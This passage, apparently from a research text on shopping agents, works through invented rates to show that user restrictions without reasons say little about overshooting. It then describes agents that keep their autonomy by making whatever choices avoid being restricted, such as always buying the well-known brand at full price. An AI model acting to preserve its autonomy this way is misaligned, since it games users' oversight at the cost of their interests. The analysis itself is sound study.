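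A restriction is weak evidence of overshooting when the user gives no reason for it. Suppose, with invented rates, that one purchase in ten overshoots, and that users restrict the agent after 60% of those purchases and after 15% of the others. Over 1,000 purchases, users would restrict the agent 60 times because it overshot and 135 times for some other reason, so overshooting would account for fewer than a third of the restrictions. The agent would learn much more by briefly asking the user what went wrong.

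An agent could also try to keep its autonomy by buying whatever makes users trust it. The adaptive agent did this to some extent, and its players did better. But in preliminary trials, an agent that always picked the safest stock kept its autonomy and earned little. A shopping agent with the same habit might always buy the well-known brand at full price without its users ever restricting it.
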